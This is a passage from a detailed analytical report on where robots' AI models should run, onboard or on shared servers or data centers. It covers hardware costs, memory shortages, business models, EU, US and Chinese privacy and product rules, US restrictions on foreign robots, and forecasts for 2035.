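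Chiam and colleagues also compare how much of the scarce materials each arrangement uses. They estimate that a shared processor needs less advanced silicon per robot than onboard Thors do once it serves more than about seven robots, and less memory once it serves more than about five. Their B300 could serve at most seven robots with DreamZero, so in their test sharing roughly breaks even on silicon and saves a little under a third of the memory.

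The memory result depends on which onboard module a maker chooses. The upcoming T3000 runs robot models about as fast as the full Thor but has 32 GB of memory instead of 128. If the comparison used that module, sharing would start to save memory at about twenty robots per processor instead of about five.

### One server on the factory floor

The case for sharing is much stronger with small models. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* tested four VLAs of up to about 5 billion parameters on an RTX 6000 Pro. With the researchers' own software, Robion, one card served an average of 20 robots while meeting 98% of its deadlines. Each deadline was the time a Thor would have needed for the same work, between 50 and 156 milliseconds. The researchers calculate that sharing cuts hardware costs by a factor of 6.8, based on prices of $5,500 for a Thor and $16,000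 for the card.

A real factory would probably save less. The $5,500 matches the price of the Thor developer kit ($5,499, according to NVIDIA's *Jetson Thor Developer Kit*), which NVIDIA says is not for production use. With the $4,999 module, the factor is 6.2. The researchers also limited Thor to 70 watts, the maximum power of a cheaper NVIDIA module, the T4000. The T4000 costs $2,999 in bulk and has 64 GB of memory, more than enough for the models, which need about 10 GB. If it ran them as fast as the restricted Thor, the factor would fall to 3.7.

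Software makes an even larger difference. On average, Robion served 6.7 times as many robots as vLLM-Omni, which the researchers call the most widely used system for models of this type. With vLLM-Omni, the same card would serve about three robots. Three Thors cost about as much as the card, so the saving would disappear.

The number of robots one card can serve also depends on how often each robot needs a new chunk. For π0, one card could serve 27 robots that each needed one chunk a second, 16 that needed two, or 9 that needed four. The researchers simulated the robots' requests and the network delay, so these numbers have not been confirmed in a factory. But with good software, the card costs less than separate Thors once four robots share it, so there is a large margin for error at twenty robots.

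Using a bigger processor did not lower the cost per robot. An H100 served 24 robots, compared with 16 for the RTX 6000 Pro in the same test, but cost about twice as much. Moving the processors to a distant data center reduced the share of requests that met their deadlines by about a fifth. Those deadlines were stricter than most robots need, but the factory would still be renting hardware it could own, and over a slower connection.

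### Shortages on both sides

Notebookcheck reports that in July 2026 the Jetson Thor went from $2,999 to $4,999 and the older AGX Orin with 32 GB doubled to $1,799. At the old prices and today's rent, the break-even point would be about 410 hours a year instead of 690, and an onboard chip would clearly be cheaper for the home robot.

NVIDIA did not explain the increase, but memory prices are the likely reason. In the same month, NVIDIA recommended the T3000 to customers as a way to cut costs "amid high memory prices". According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint found that revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose 369% in a year while shipments grew by about 4%, so the average price must have risen to about four and a half times its earlier level.

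Robots use the same type of memory as phones. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports that this memory remains in tight supply because manufacturers are shifting production to server memory. Robot makers are small customers in this market, and they can't do without memory because every robot with an onboard model needs its own copy of the weights.

Data centers are paying more as well. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory and storage chips will take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027. According to Sarı, the median rent for the newest group of processors rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, partly because newer models joined the group. Only 10% of B300 listings were confirmed as available. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes clusters of processors as hard to rent.

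Both shortages may last through much of 2027. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two or three quarters. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts add up to a further price rise of between 8% and 31% during 2027 (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*). A robot maker may therefore be unable to get enough modules at any reasonable price, which the break-even formula doesn't account for.

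Makers can respond by using less memory. NVIDIA reports that two humanoid companies, UBTech and Agile Robots, trimmed their software by up to 15 GB and moved from the 64 GB version of AGX Orin to the 32 GB version. At the new list prices, the switch saves $1,200 per robot. The T2000, another Thor module due in early 2027, will have only 16 GB, but also half the memory bandwidth, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules*.

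Advanced chip production is a smaller problem for now. Thor is made with the same TSMC process as NVIDIA's Blackwell data-center processors, so the two compete for factory capacity. (Tom's Hardware names a newer TSMC process, but also describes Jetson modules competing for constrained supply.) But Chiam and colleagues estimate that a million robot chips in 2030 would need only about ten thousand silicon wafers, far fewer than data-center chips use. They expect supply to tighten only when robots need tens of millions of chips a year, well after 2030. Their argument that the arrangement using less silicon will win therefore has little bearing on the next few years.

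### Chip makers and cloud providers

NVIDIA earns money whether robots think onboard or in data centers, but it earns much more from data centers. It reported that data centers brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists the other $8.2 billion as "Edge Computing", which must include everything else NVIDIA sells, from gaming cards to robot modules. Chiam and colleagues put NVIDIA's gross margin in the mid-to-high 70s percent on Blackwell processors and in the mid-60s on Jetson. When factory capacity or memory is short, NVIDIA has good reason to serve data centers first.

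NVIDIA also has reason to keep selling robot modules, because a customer who can't get one may switch to a competitor. After the July price rise, a developer on the Open Robotics forum started a thread titled *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%* to ask which boards others were using from companies such as AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. Qualcomm has a clearer interest in onboard computing than NVIDIA, since most of its business is chips for phones and other devices.

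Cloud providers gain most if robots call large models all day. If robots ran their models onboard, the providers would probably still sell training and data storage, but they would lose the steadier income from inference. On-site servers also threaten cloud providers, unless the providers install and manage those servers themselves. Google owns data centers, designs AI processors and develops robot models, so it can afford to offer an onboard model if that model also brings customers to its remote planner.

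Much of the evidence on where robots should think comes from companies with a stake in the answer. NVIDIA staff wrote most of the VLA-Perf and DreamZero papers. Microsoft, which co-wrote the Berkeley tests, rents out processors, and SoftBank is a mobile operator. SemiAnalysis helps AI labs find processors to rent. Such companies choose which comparisons to run, though their stake doesn't make the measurements wrong. The Max Planck researchers behind Robion have no cloud service to sell, but their paper promotes their own server software.

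### Selling access to a model

Developers of language models mostly sell access over the internet and charge by use. In July 2026, the robotics researcher Chris Paxton doubted that this business would work for robotics. The costs above support that doubt for models that generate every movement. A busy robot calls such a model all day, so its owner soon saves money by buying hardware to run it. Network stalls also make remote control harder to sell than a chatbot. A robot maker can also adapt a free model to its own robot and run it without paying for access.

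The case against Paxton is strongest for planners, because they are called less often, tolerate delay and benefit more from a large model's general knowledge. Remote planning is already a business on a small scale, as Google's planner and Spot's inspection service show. Remote action models could also become a good business if they grew much faster than onboard chips, as Physical Intelligence expects, because customers would then be paying for abilities that no onboard chip could provide.

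Selling access over a network also keeps the weights secret. A developer that installs its model in thousands of robots has to expect someone to take one apart. Encryption makes copying harder, but the chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, and the robot's owner can examine the chip for as long as they like. A stolen copy could run on a competitor's robots. This may be one reason Google limits its onboard model to trusted testers while offering its planner more widely, though caution about safety would also explain that.

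NVIDIA has less need to keep its models secret because it sells the chips that models run on. Every robot maker that adopts one of its open Cosmos 3 models is a potential buyer of its hardware.

Training data gives developers another reason to stay connected to robots, but not a strong reason to run the model remotely. A remote model receives the camera images anyway, and the owner can't refuse to send them without losing the service. But a robot that runs its model onboard can record the same images and upload them later. Two hours of video at 12 Mbps comes to about 11 GB, which a home connection with a 20 Mbps upload speed could send overnight in about 70 minutes. The robot could also upload only recordings of its failures, which are probably the most useful for training.

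### Subscriptions and the price of a robot

At the bulk price, a Thor would cost a quarter of the $20,000 that 1X charges for NEO, so moving the model to a server could let a maker charge noticeably less for its robot. But the maker would have to pay for the server every year, even if the customer pays only once. At the on-demand rent in the first example, using the server two hours a day for five years would cost about $4,900, almost exactly the price of the Thor. The maker would also bear the risk that rents rise or that customers use their robots for six hours a day instead of two.

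A monthly fee solves this problem for the maker. NEO's alternative price of $499 a month comes to about $6,000 a year, and the same rent would take about 16% of that. One-time sales therefore favor onboard models, while subscriptions make remote ones easier to pay for. But a maker can also charge monthly for updates, repairs or a human operator while the robot runs its model onboard.

AI companies may also want to use robots to sell their other services. TechRadar's *Meta's rumored humanoid robot is another AI services Trojan horse*, an opinion piece from November 2026, argues that robots will bring paid AI services into people's homes. It cites a report that Meta may be building a humanoid to give its AI assistant, Muse, a physical form. Such a robot could hold its conversations through a data center and still move its arms with an onboard model, because the company would be selling the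 conversation.

### Network operators

A robot that sends 12 Mbps of video while it works uploads about 4 terabytes a year if it works two hours a day, and about 22 terabytes if it works two factory shifts. Home broadband often has a flat price, and a factory's own Wi-Fi has no charge per gigabyte, but the operator of an outdoor robot on a mobile network might pay for every gigabyte. At an assumed $1 per gigabyte, uploading video for even two hours a day would cost about $3,900 a year, nearly four times as much as the Thor.

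Operators therefore gain from remote models, and they could charge extra for reserved capacity or for processors near their base stations. But their product is difficult to sell, because a robot maker would want a guarantee against rare stalls, and an operator that gave one might have to pay when a stall made a robot drop something.

### Liability and the fear of dependence

With an onboard model, the robot maker usually controls the chip, the software and the moving parts. If a remote model contributes to an accident, the model developer, the cloud provider and the network operator may also be involved, and each can blame the others. Model developers might prefer to sell plans and leave the robot maker responsible for every movement. An advantage of remote models is that the developer can correct a dangerous fault once for all robots and keep a record of what the model did, but this could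 also make it harder for the developer to deny responsibility.

Customers who rely on a remote model worry about losing control of it, because its owner can raise the price, change how the model behaves, or close the service. A robot that runs its model onboard still depends on its maker for updates and repairs, and often on NVIDIA for its chip, but it doesn't stop working the day a contract ends. A factory with its own server and a licensed copy of the model is almost as independent, provided the model's owner can't end the license remotely.

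Sharing a server also means that each failure affects more robots. A broken Thor stops one robot, but a broken eight-processor server would stop all 56 robots in the SemiAnalysis example. In the earlier table, sharing a server card saves the factory about $760 per robot a year compared with buying Thors. If we assume an hour of a robot's work is worth $20, 38 extra hours of downtime per robot a year, less than 1% of its working time, would cancel the saving. A factory that shares a server therefore has good reason to buy a spare and to give its robots enough onboard ability to keep working while someone switches to the spare.

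## Which way do privacy and security laws push?

Privacy law gives robot makers good reasons to process camera images onboard, but it generally doesn't require them to. EU product rules apply wherever the model runs, and some assume the robot has a connection. The new US import restrictions depend mainly on where a robot and its parts come from. Moving a foreign robot's model from a server to an onboard chip would not lift the restrictions, though removing the robot's network hardware might.

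### Cameras in a European home

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people, including video of them. It exempts purely personal or household activity. If a home robot runs its model onboard and sends nothing out, the owner is normally the only one using the images, so the exemption probably applies and the maker handles no personal data. But in the 2014 *Ryneš* case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption did not cover a home security camera that also filmed the street, so it may not cover a robot that films the street while taking out the trash. Businesses don't get the exemption, so the GDPR applies to a shop's robot even if every image stays inside the machine.

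When a robot sends images to a server, the company that decides how to use them is the "controller" under the GDPR and needs a legal basis. Its contract with the owner can cover the images that a remote model needs to clear the table. But guests and children haven't signed that contract, and asking every visitor for consent is impractical. For them, the company would probably rely on its "legitimate interests", which it has to weigh against those of the people in the images. This basis is easier to defend if the server deletes each image once the robot has moved than if the company keeps it to train the next model.

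The GDPR also requires data minimization, which means using only the data necessary for the purpose. If an onboard model can fold towels as well as a remote one, a maker will struggle to argue that it needs to stream video of the bedroom. The argument is stronger for a task that only a large remote model can do, so the rule should favor onboard models more as they improve. The law still lets the maker choose, but a cautious company may prefer onboard computing because nobody can steal images from its servers if it never receives them.

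Controllers must also inform the people they film. In a December 2025 ruling on body cameras worn by ticket inspectors in Stockholm, the Court of Justice held that passengers must get the key information when they are filmed. A sign can give the basics and refer people elsewhere for the rest. A delivery robot could display such a sign whether it processes its footage onboard or in a data center.

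Sending data abroad needs a further justification. An EU decision from 2023 allows transfers to US companies that have joined a certification scheme, but no such decision exists for China. Letting someone in another country view the data can count as a transfer even if the recordings stay in Europe. In May 2025 Ireland's regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because the company had not shown that European data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it remotely. Devanthro has demonstrated an operator in Shenzhen steering a robot in Munich, and doing the same in a customer's home could raise the same problem. Running a remote model in a European data center would avoid it, so the transfer rules favor local servers about as much as onboard chips.

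Onboard computing makes compliance easier only if the data stays onboard. Suppose a home robot computes every movement itself but uploads video of its failures each night. Its maker holds recordings of the owner's home and needs a legal basis, a retention period and protection against theft, just as it would with a remote model. It may hold more footage than a competitor that runs its robots from a server but discards each image after a second. Smaller uploads can matter as well. Researchers have found Unitree robots sending telemetry to servers in China. A separate EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, generally requires the user's consent before a company reads information from a device, unless this is strictly necessary for a service the user requested.

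### Faces in Illinois, exports from China

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and some of the strictest rules for robots come from state laws on biometric data. A 2008 Illinois law requires a company to get a person's written release before it collects their face scan or voiceprint. People can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. A 2024 amendment limits each person to one award, however often the company scanned them. Still, if 10,000 robots in Illinois each recognized the faces of 30 different visitors without a release, the company could owe $300 million at the lower rate.

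Keeping the scans on the device is a good but uncertain defense. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court rejected a claim over fingerprint and face unlocking because the data stayed on the users' own phones and the users controlled it. A year earlier, a federal court had allowed a claim over face grouping in Apple's photo software to proceed, although that data was also on the device. The users in that case said they could not turn the scanning off, and a guest who meets a robot at the door has even less choice.

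Makers can avoid most of this risk by leaving out face recognition. A robot doesn't need to know whose cup it is picking up, so this precaution works equally well with a remote model. Makers also have reason to be cautious in Texas, where the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion over face recognition.

China restricts sending personal data out of the country. Since March 2024, a company has needed a government security assessment before it exports sensitive information about more than 10,000 people in a year. Below that number, it usually needs a standard contract or a certificate. Sensitive information includes biometric data and anything about children under 14. A foreign robot maker that exported such data on three people per home would reach the threshold at about 3,300 homes. It could avoid exporting the data by running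 the model on the robot or on a server in China.

China's 2021 rules for car data show the clearest official preference for onboard computing. They encourage carmakers to process data inside the vehicle unless sending it out is really necessary. They don't make onboard processing compulsory, and they don't apply to household robots, though regulators could easily adapt them for robots.

### Connections, updates and logs in EU product law

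Three EU laws regulate robots as products. Most of their duties had not yet taken effect by December 2026.

| Law | Main date for robot makers | Effect on where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027 | None directly, but mobile robots need remote supervision and a safe response to a lost link |
| Cyber Resilience Act | December 11, 2027, with some reporting duties since September 11, 2026 | None directly, but makers need a way to deliver updates |
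| AI Act, for AI in machinery | August 2, 2027 in the original law; the European Commission proposed August 2, 2028 | None directly, but high-risk systems must keep logs |

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) has the most specific rules on connections. A failed wireless link must not create a hazard, so the robot with the pan of hot water would need to be able to stop safely using its onboard systems alone. Autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that lets a person receive information from the machine and remotely stop it or move it to a safe position, so even a maker that runs everything onboard may have to fit a radio. Shutdown bills and local permits can add further requirements. The regulation excludes many household appliances, so it applies more clearly to a warehouse robot than to one that folds laundry at home.

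It also requires the machine to keep a log of safety software versions and interventions for five years. If the machine's behavior can change through learning, it must also record safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. An onboard computer can store these logs, although a company with thousands of robots may find it easier to collect them on a server.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products that connect to a device or network, even indirectly. If a robot can't perform one of its functions without software on its maker's server, that software counts as part of the product, so a maker can't avoid the Act by moving the model to a data center. The maker must fix security flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years and, where appropriate, turn on automatic security updates by default. It could meet the update duty with a robot that connects once a week. Makers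 must also report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it.

Under the AI Act, the strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In machinery, these are mainly AI systems that serve a safety function and need approval from an outside body. A network that stops a robot arm when a person comes near could qualify, while one that only chooses how to fold a shirt might not. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and people must be able to interrupt the systems. Companies must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act also applies to providers outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it, so a company controlling an arm in Turin from a data center in Texas would have to comply.

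### The US ban on new foreign robots

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates devices that use radio or connect to networks, added foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of security risks. New models of listed devices can't get the authorization they need for import or sale. The FCC (2026) quotes a finding by national security agencies that hostile actors could use such robots to spy on Americans or to "remotely commandeer the robots". The agencies also objected to depending on foreign suppliers. Their evidence included a flaw that exposed camera feeds and interior maps from thousands of household robots, according to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

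The FCC defines advanced robotic devices broadly. According to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, the robot must move on the ground, operate at a distance from a human, and weigh more than 4.4 pounds including any docking station. It must also contain a sensor, a component capable of a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and controlling software "running either locally or remotely". Humanoids and four-legged robots are named as examples, but K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the FCC has confirmed robot vacuums and lawn mowers can qualify too. Exclusions include fixed industrial arms, medical devices and connected cars.

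A robot counts as "foreign-produced" unless its maker manufactures it in the United States and domestic parts account for more than 65% of the cost of all components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) notes that the ban covers robots from allied countries, not just China, and can also cover robots assembled in the United States from imported parts.

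This cost test could discourage onboard computing. Suppose an American maker builds a robot from $15,000 worth of parts, including a $4,999 Jetson Thor made abroad. The Thor accounts for a third of the cost and leaves only about $250 for other foreign parts. If the maker runs the model on a server and fits a $399 Orin Nano instead, it can spend about $3,200 on other foreign parts. Under the 2029 threshold, the robot with the Thor would fail even if every other part were American. A module made in the United States would remove the problem.

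Models that the FCC had already authorized can stay on sale, and people can keep using robots they own. Until at least January 1, 2029, a waiver lets makers send these models software updates that protect consumers, such as security patches. Sidley warns that the waiver doesn't cover hardware changes. The testing firm Nemko writes that a model loses its exemption if the maker changes a physical part that carries logic. Cooley (2026) says makers may be able to petition for hardware changes, but probably not for ones that improve performance.

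A foreign maker therefore can't count on fitting a faster chip to an exempt robot. It could still improve a model that runs on a server, because that doesn't change the robot's hardware. Older foreign robots may come to rely more on servers as a result, although remote control is one of the dangers the agencies cited.

New foreign models can enter the U.S. market with a Conditional Approval from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). Applicants must disclose where their parts and software come from, submit a plan to move manufacturing to the United States, and apply by January 1, 2028. The FCC can also grant waivers. TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside* reports a waiver for Intel's foreign-made factory robots.

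### What Congress might add

Representative John Moolenaar and two colleagues introduced the GUARD Act in June 2026. It would give national security agencies a year to review humanoid and four-legged robots from China and other adversary nations. According to the House Select Committee on China's *GUARD Act Endorsements*, products that pose an unacceptable risk would go on the FCC's Covered List, as would any that the agencies failed to review in time. The FCC has already blocked new models of this kind, so the bill would mainly make that policy harder for a later administration to reverse. On the day of the FCC's decision, Moolenaar gave that reason for passing the bill. It was still in committee in September, according to PolicyRisk's *GUARD Act of 2026* (2026).

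The House version of the annual defense bill, passed on July 22, includes a different measure with the same short name. Section 163, the "Guarding Unregulated AI Robots from Deployment Act", would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries. The defense bill would also require the Pentagon to start determining whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide, a step taken from Moolenaar's bill, according to House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House-Passed NDAA* (2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) still compared the House bill with a Senate committee's version, so neither provision was law by then.

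The American Security Robotics Act, which Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced in March 2026, would bar agencies across the federal government from buying ground robots from companies based in or controlled by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. A year later, agencies would have to stop operating these robots, and nobody could spend federal grants on them. The Senate bill was still in committee in June, according to WTFVote's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026). The House version was in committee as of April.

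### Could an offline robot avoid these rules?

| Measure | Which robots | Would being offline help? |
|---|---|---|
| FCC listing, in force | New models that fail the US manufacturing and parts test | Yes, probably, if the robot contains no component capable of 200 kbps |
| GUARD Act, proposed | Humanoid and four-legged robots from adversary nations | Unclear |
| Section 163, proposed | Humanoids from adversary nations, for Pentagon purchases | Probably not |
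| American Security Robotics Act, proposed | Ground robots from companies tied to four nations, for federal use | Only for four departments, under an exemption |

The FCC's test depends on what hardware the robot contains, so a maker could not avoid it by switching off the Wi-Fi. The maker would have to leave out the Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, cellular and fast wired connections. A robot with only a very slow radio might also fall outside the test. The FCC's 200 kbps limit is about a thirtieth of the lowest video rate in the Berkeley and Microsoft tests. That is too little for ordinary camera video but more than enough for a heartbeat signal or a short text command.

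Few makers would want to sell such a robot, since they would have to deliver every software update by hand. The FCC could also close the gap. In August 2026 it revised its rule for power inverters, which convert current for the electricity grid, to include devices designed to accept a communication component. The robot rule covers only devices that contain one, according to Cooley's comparison of the two definitions. If the FCC applied the inverter wording to robots, the ban would also cover robots that have only an empty slot for a radio.

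The GUARD Act, U.S. Congress' *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026* (2026), is harder to interpret. The bill refers to "robotics communications equipment or services". That phrase might not cover a robot with no communications equipment, but the word "services" might extend it to a remote model.

The restrictions in the U.S. Senate's *American Security Robotics Act of 2026* (2026) depend on who made the robot and have little to do with connectivity. But connectivity can matter under the bill's exemption for the Departments of Homeland Security, Defense, State and Justice. One way to qualify is to modify the robot so that it can no longer exchange data with the foreign company and poses no cybersecurity risk. The use must also serve the national interest. An onboard model would make the modification easier, but a robot that relies on an American server could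 also qualify, because the only link that must be cut is the one to the foreign company.

Because the FCC's listing focuses on manufacturing, it could miss a robot that a company builds in Ohio from American parts, even if a model in Shanghai controls its every movement. A 2025 Justice Department rule restricts some bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China, which might interfere with such an arrangement, but it doesn't regulate who controls a robot. The US rule for connected cars comes closer to doing that. Starting with model year 2027, it bans certain software with ties to China or Russia, wherever the car is built.

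## What split is likely by the mid-2030s?

By 2035, about 80% of robots driven by large neural networks will probably compute their movements onboard, while more than half will use a nearby server or a data center for planning. Roughly 60% will be able to do useful work for an hour without a network connection. These estimates rely heavily on judgment, because the main published forecasts of where robots will think give no percentages.

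### What others expect

Chiam and colleagues say a "cascade" is inevitable, with some robots thinking onboard and others sending heavy computation to data centers. They expect the biggest model builders, such as NVIDIA and Google DeepMind, to favor data centers and leave only a small model on the robot for low-level control and safety. Smaller builders may start onboard and later adopt whatever mix works best for their business. The main reason for the split is that some robots need to be more general than others. A robot that repeats one job needs little planning, so its whole model can be small, while a robot that takes on open-ended jobs needs a large planner.

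Microsoft's Ananthanarayanan and colleagues argue for moving inference off the robot because this can raise task success, save energy and make room for more advanced models. The last reason is the strongest, since their tests showed no gain in task success over an onboard Thor. *Rethinking Mobile Robot Architecture with 5G Advanced, 6G, and Network-Centric Compute*, from the IT services company Wipro, goes further. It argues that putting the most powerful computer possible in the robot is the wrong long-term design, and gives Tesla's Optimus as the leading example of that design.

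Sunday and Figure have chosen onboard models for their robots, and parts of the chip industry agree. IDC's *Physical AI and Robotics Take Center Stage at Computex Taipei 2026* (2026) describes a speech by Rafael Sotomayor, head of the chip maker NXP. He argued that a machine has to react within milliseconds without querying the cloud, and that no single failure should be able to stop it. NXP's design has separate layers for reasoning, coordination and reflexes. Liao reports a similar "big brain, small brain" design across the humanoid industry. NXP sells chips for the lower layers, so it gains if other makers adopt this design.

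Much of this disagreement comes from discussing different layers. Sotomayor's point about milliseconds applies to reflexes, while Chiam and colleagues mostly want to move planning off the robot. The Next Web's claim that a robot can have only two of intelligence, speed and independence from the network fairly describes a single model, but a robot can combine a small onboard model with a large remote one. The real dispute is whether large action models, such as DreamZero, will be enough better than smaller ones to justify depending on a network.

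People have been predicting cloud-run robots for years. SD Times (2008) reported that Tandy Trower, who ran Microsoft's robotics group, expected robots to use strong broadband connections to offload processing to the cloud or to other computers in the home. Bill Huang, founder of the cloud-robot startup CloudMinds, predicted in *Robots with Their Heads in the Clouds* that "very smart cloud-robots" would be part of daily life in the not-too-distant future. Broadband has improved greatly since 2008, but no robot on general sale is known to have its limbs controlled by a large remote model. This is only weak evidence against remote computing, because until recently there were no large robot models worth running anywhere.

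### How many robots and chips

Goldman Sachs expects humanoid sales of 75,000 in 2026, 890,000 in 2030 and 6.5 million in 2035, according to 龙 in *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. Yole Group's *Humanoid Robots 2026* forecasts 136,000 in 2030 and 2.1 million in 2035. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in 2030 in China alone, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026). The same article puts worldwide shipments in 2025 at about 13,000.

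If sales grow steadily between 2030 and 2035 and each robot lasts six years, as Yole assumes, about 5 million humanoids would be in use at the end of 2035 on Yole's numbers and about 18 million on Goldman's. *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025) reports a Morgan Stanley estimate of 13 million.

These forecasts change quickly. Goldman Sachs (2024) predicted sales of 1.4 million robots in 2035, four times its previous estimate. Its latest figure is more than four times the 2024 one.

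Forecasts of chip spending differ even more. Goldman expects each humanoid to contain a computing module worth $1,500 to more than $4,000. At 6.5 million robots, that comes to $10 billion to $26 billion in 2035. Yole expects all the chips in a humanoid, including those in its sensors, to make up about 5% of the price by then. Its sales figures imply an average price of about $24,000, so the chips would cost about $1,200. A Thor costs $4,999 today, so Yole's forecast implies that onboard computers will be either much cheaper or much weaker.

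Older chip forecasts already look too low. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Targets Advanced Humanoid Applications* (2025) predicted that the humanoid chip market would pass $48 million by 2028. At the Thor's old bulk price of $2,999, $48 million would buy 16,000 modules, about a fifth of the number of humanoids Goldman expects in 2026. *Morgan Stanley projects a humanoids chip TAM of $305B by 2045* (2025) reports a possible market thousands of times larger by 2045.

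None of these forecasts separates robots that run their action model onboard from robots that don't. Goldman's price range suggests its analysts expect a substantial computer in every humanoid, but they may only be extrapolating from today's designs.

### What robotaxis, phones and drones suggest

Robotaxis combine onboard driving with remote advice. Waymo's cars compute their own driving, and in unclear situations they can request help from a remote employee, who answers a question or suggests a path but doesn't steer. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights. The cars were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation first, and the requests piled up. So a robot with a very capable onboard model can still get stuck when remote help is slow, if its maker designed it to request that help.

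Cars are a poor guide to slow indoor robots. A robot folding a shirt can safely pause for a second, but a car on a highway can't. An electric car also has a battery of perhaps 60 to 90 kilowatt-hours, at least 30 times the capacity of the humanoid battery in the earlier example, so it can power a much bigger computer. The business model for cars may apply to robots better than the technology does. Goldman Sachs suggests that owners of self-driving cars might pay a monthly fee for remote assistance, and a home-robot maker could charge one too.

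Phone makers have moved some AI onto the device but kept the largest models on servers. Patel and Wisdom (2023) argued in *On Device AI* that AI would run mainly on servers because GPT-4 needed several machines costing about $250,000 each. A year later, Apple announced a model of about 3 billion parameters for its phones, with a larger one on servers for harder requests. Processing for voice assistants has moved in both directions. Apple put Siri's speech recognition on the iPhone in 2021, while Amazon removed the option of processing Echo recordings locally in 2025, as it introduced a more capable assistant. Home robots could split planning the way phones split AI, handling simple requests onboard and sending hard ones to servers.

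The comparison with phones works less well for movement. *Why Edge AI Matters More for Robots Than for Phones* points out that a slow answer is inconvenient on a phone but can be dangerous on a robot. Robots also have more energy for computing. A phone battery stores about 15 watt-hours, less than a hundredth of the humanoid's 2 kilowatt-hours. Robots and phones do share some history. Carr notes that NVIDIA's Jetson modules descend from Tegra, a chip line that failed to win the phone market.

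In the war in Ukraine, jamming cut the radio links between drones and their pilots. Some makers responded by making drones more autonomous, adding onboard software that keeps a drone flying toward a target it has already seen. Others replaced the radio link with a long fiber-optic cable, which radio jammers can't block.

The autonomous drones have a much narrower task than a household robot, since following an object on camera needs far less computing than picking it up, folding it and putting it away. Ordinary homes and factories also don't have to deal with jammers. Drones may still use outside computers for work that can wait. Stanford HAI describes an algorithm that decides when a drone should send images away for closer analysis, based on available bandwidth and how new the information is.

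### Estimates for 2035

The percentages in the table are this reference's own estimates. Each is the chance that a randomly chosen robot of that kind, in everyday use in 2035 and driven by a large neural network, fits the description. The estimates exclude robots that a person steers most of the time. "Planning" refers to the largest planner that the robot normally uses. A computer in a cabinet that serves a single robot arm counts as onboard.

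| Robot | Where the action layer runs | Where the planning layer runs | Useful work for an hour with no network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | Onboard 50–75%, on-site 20–45%, data center 1–8% | Onboard 25–50%, on-site 25–50%, data center 15–35% | 50–75% |
| Warehouse | Onboard 75–90%, on-site 8–20%, data center 1–6% | Onboard 30–55%, on-site 15–35%, data center 20–45% | 25–55% |
| Home | Onboard 75–92%, on-site 1–7%, data center 5–20% | Onboard 20–45%, on-site 1–7%, data center 50–75% | 55–80% |
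| Outdoor, civilian | Onboard 88–97%, on-site 0–5%, data center 1–9% | Onboard 40–65%, on-site 2–10%, data center 30–55% | 58–84% |
| Military | Onboard 93–99%, nearby vehicle or post 1–5%, data center 0–2% | Onboard 50–75%, nearby vehicle or post 15–35%, data center 5–20% | 68–94% |

"No network" includes the local one, so a factory robot that depends on a server down the hall counts as unable to work. The last column comes from this formula:

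share able to work offline = (share with an onboard action layer × chance that such a robot can and may continue) + (share with a remote action layer × chance that it has a good enough fallback)

**Factory.** Shared servers have the best chance here because one owner controls the network and, in the Max Planck tests, one card served about 20 robots. *Inferential*, a developer's article, adds that many factory robots are bolted to the floor, so they don't lose their connection by moving around. But one broken server stops many robots. Factory jobs are repetitive, so 85% of robots with an onboard action layer could probably continue without a planner. Perhaps 25% of the others would have a good fallback. Using the middle value of 62% for onboard action, the formula gives (62% × 85%) + (38% × 25%), or about 62%.

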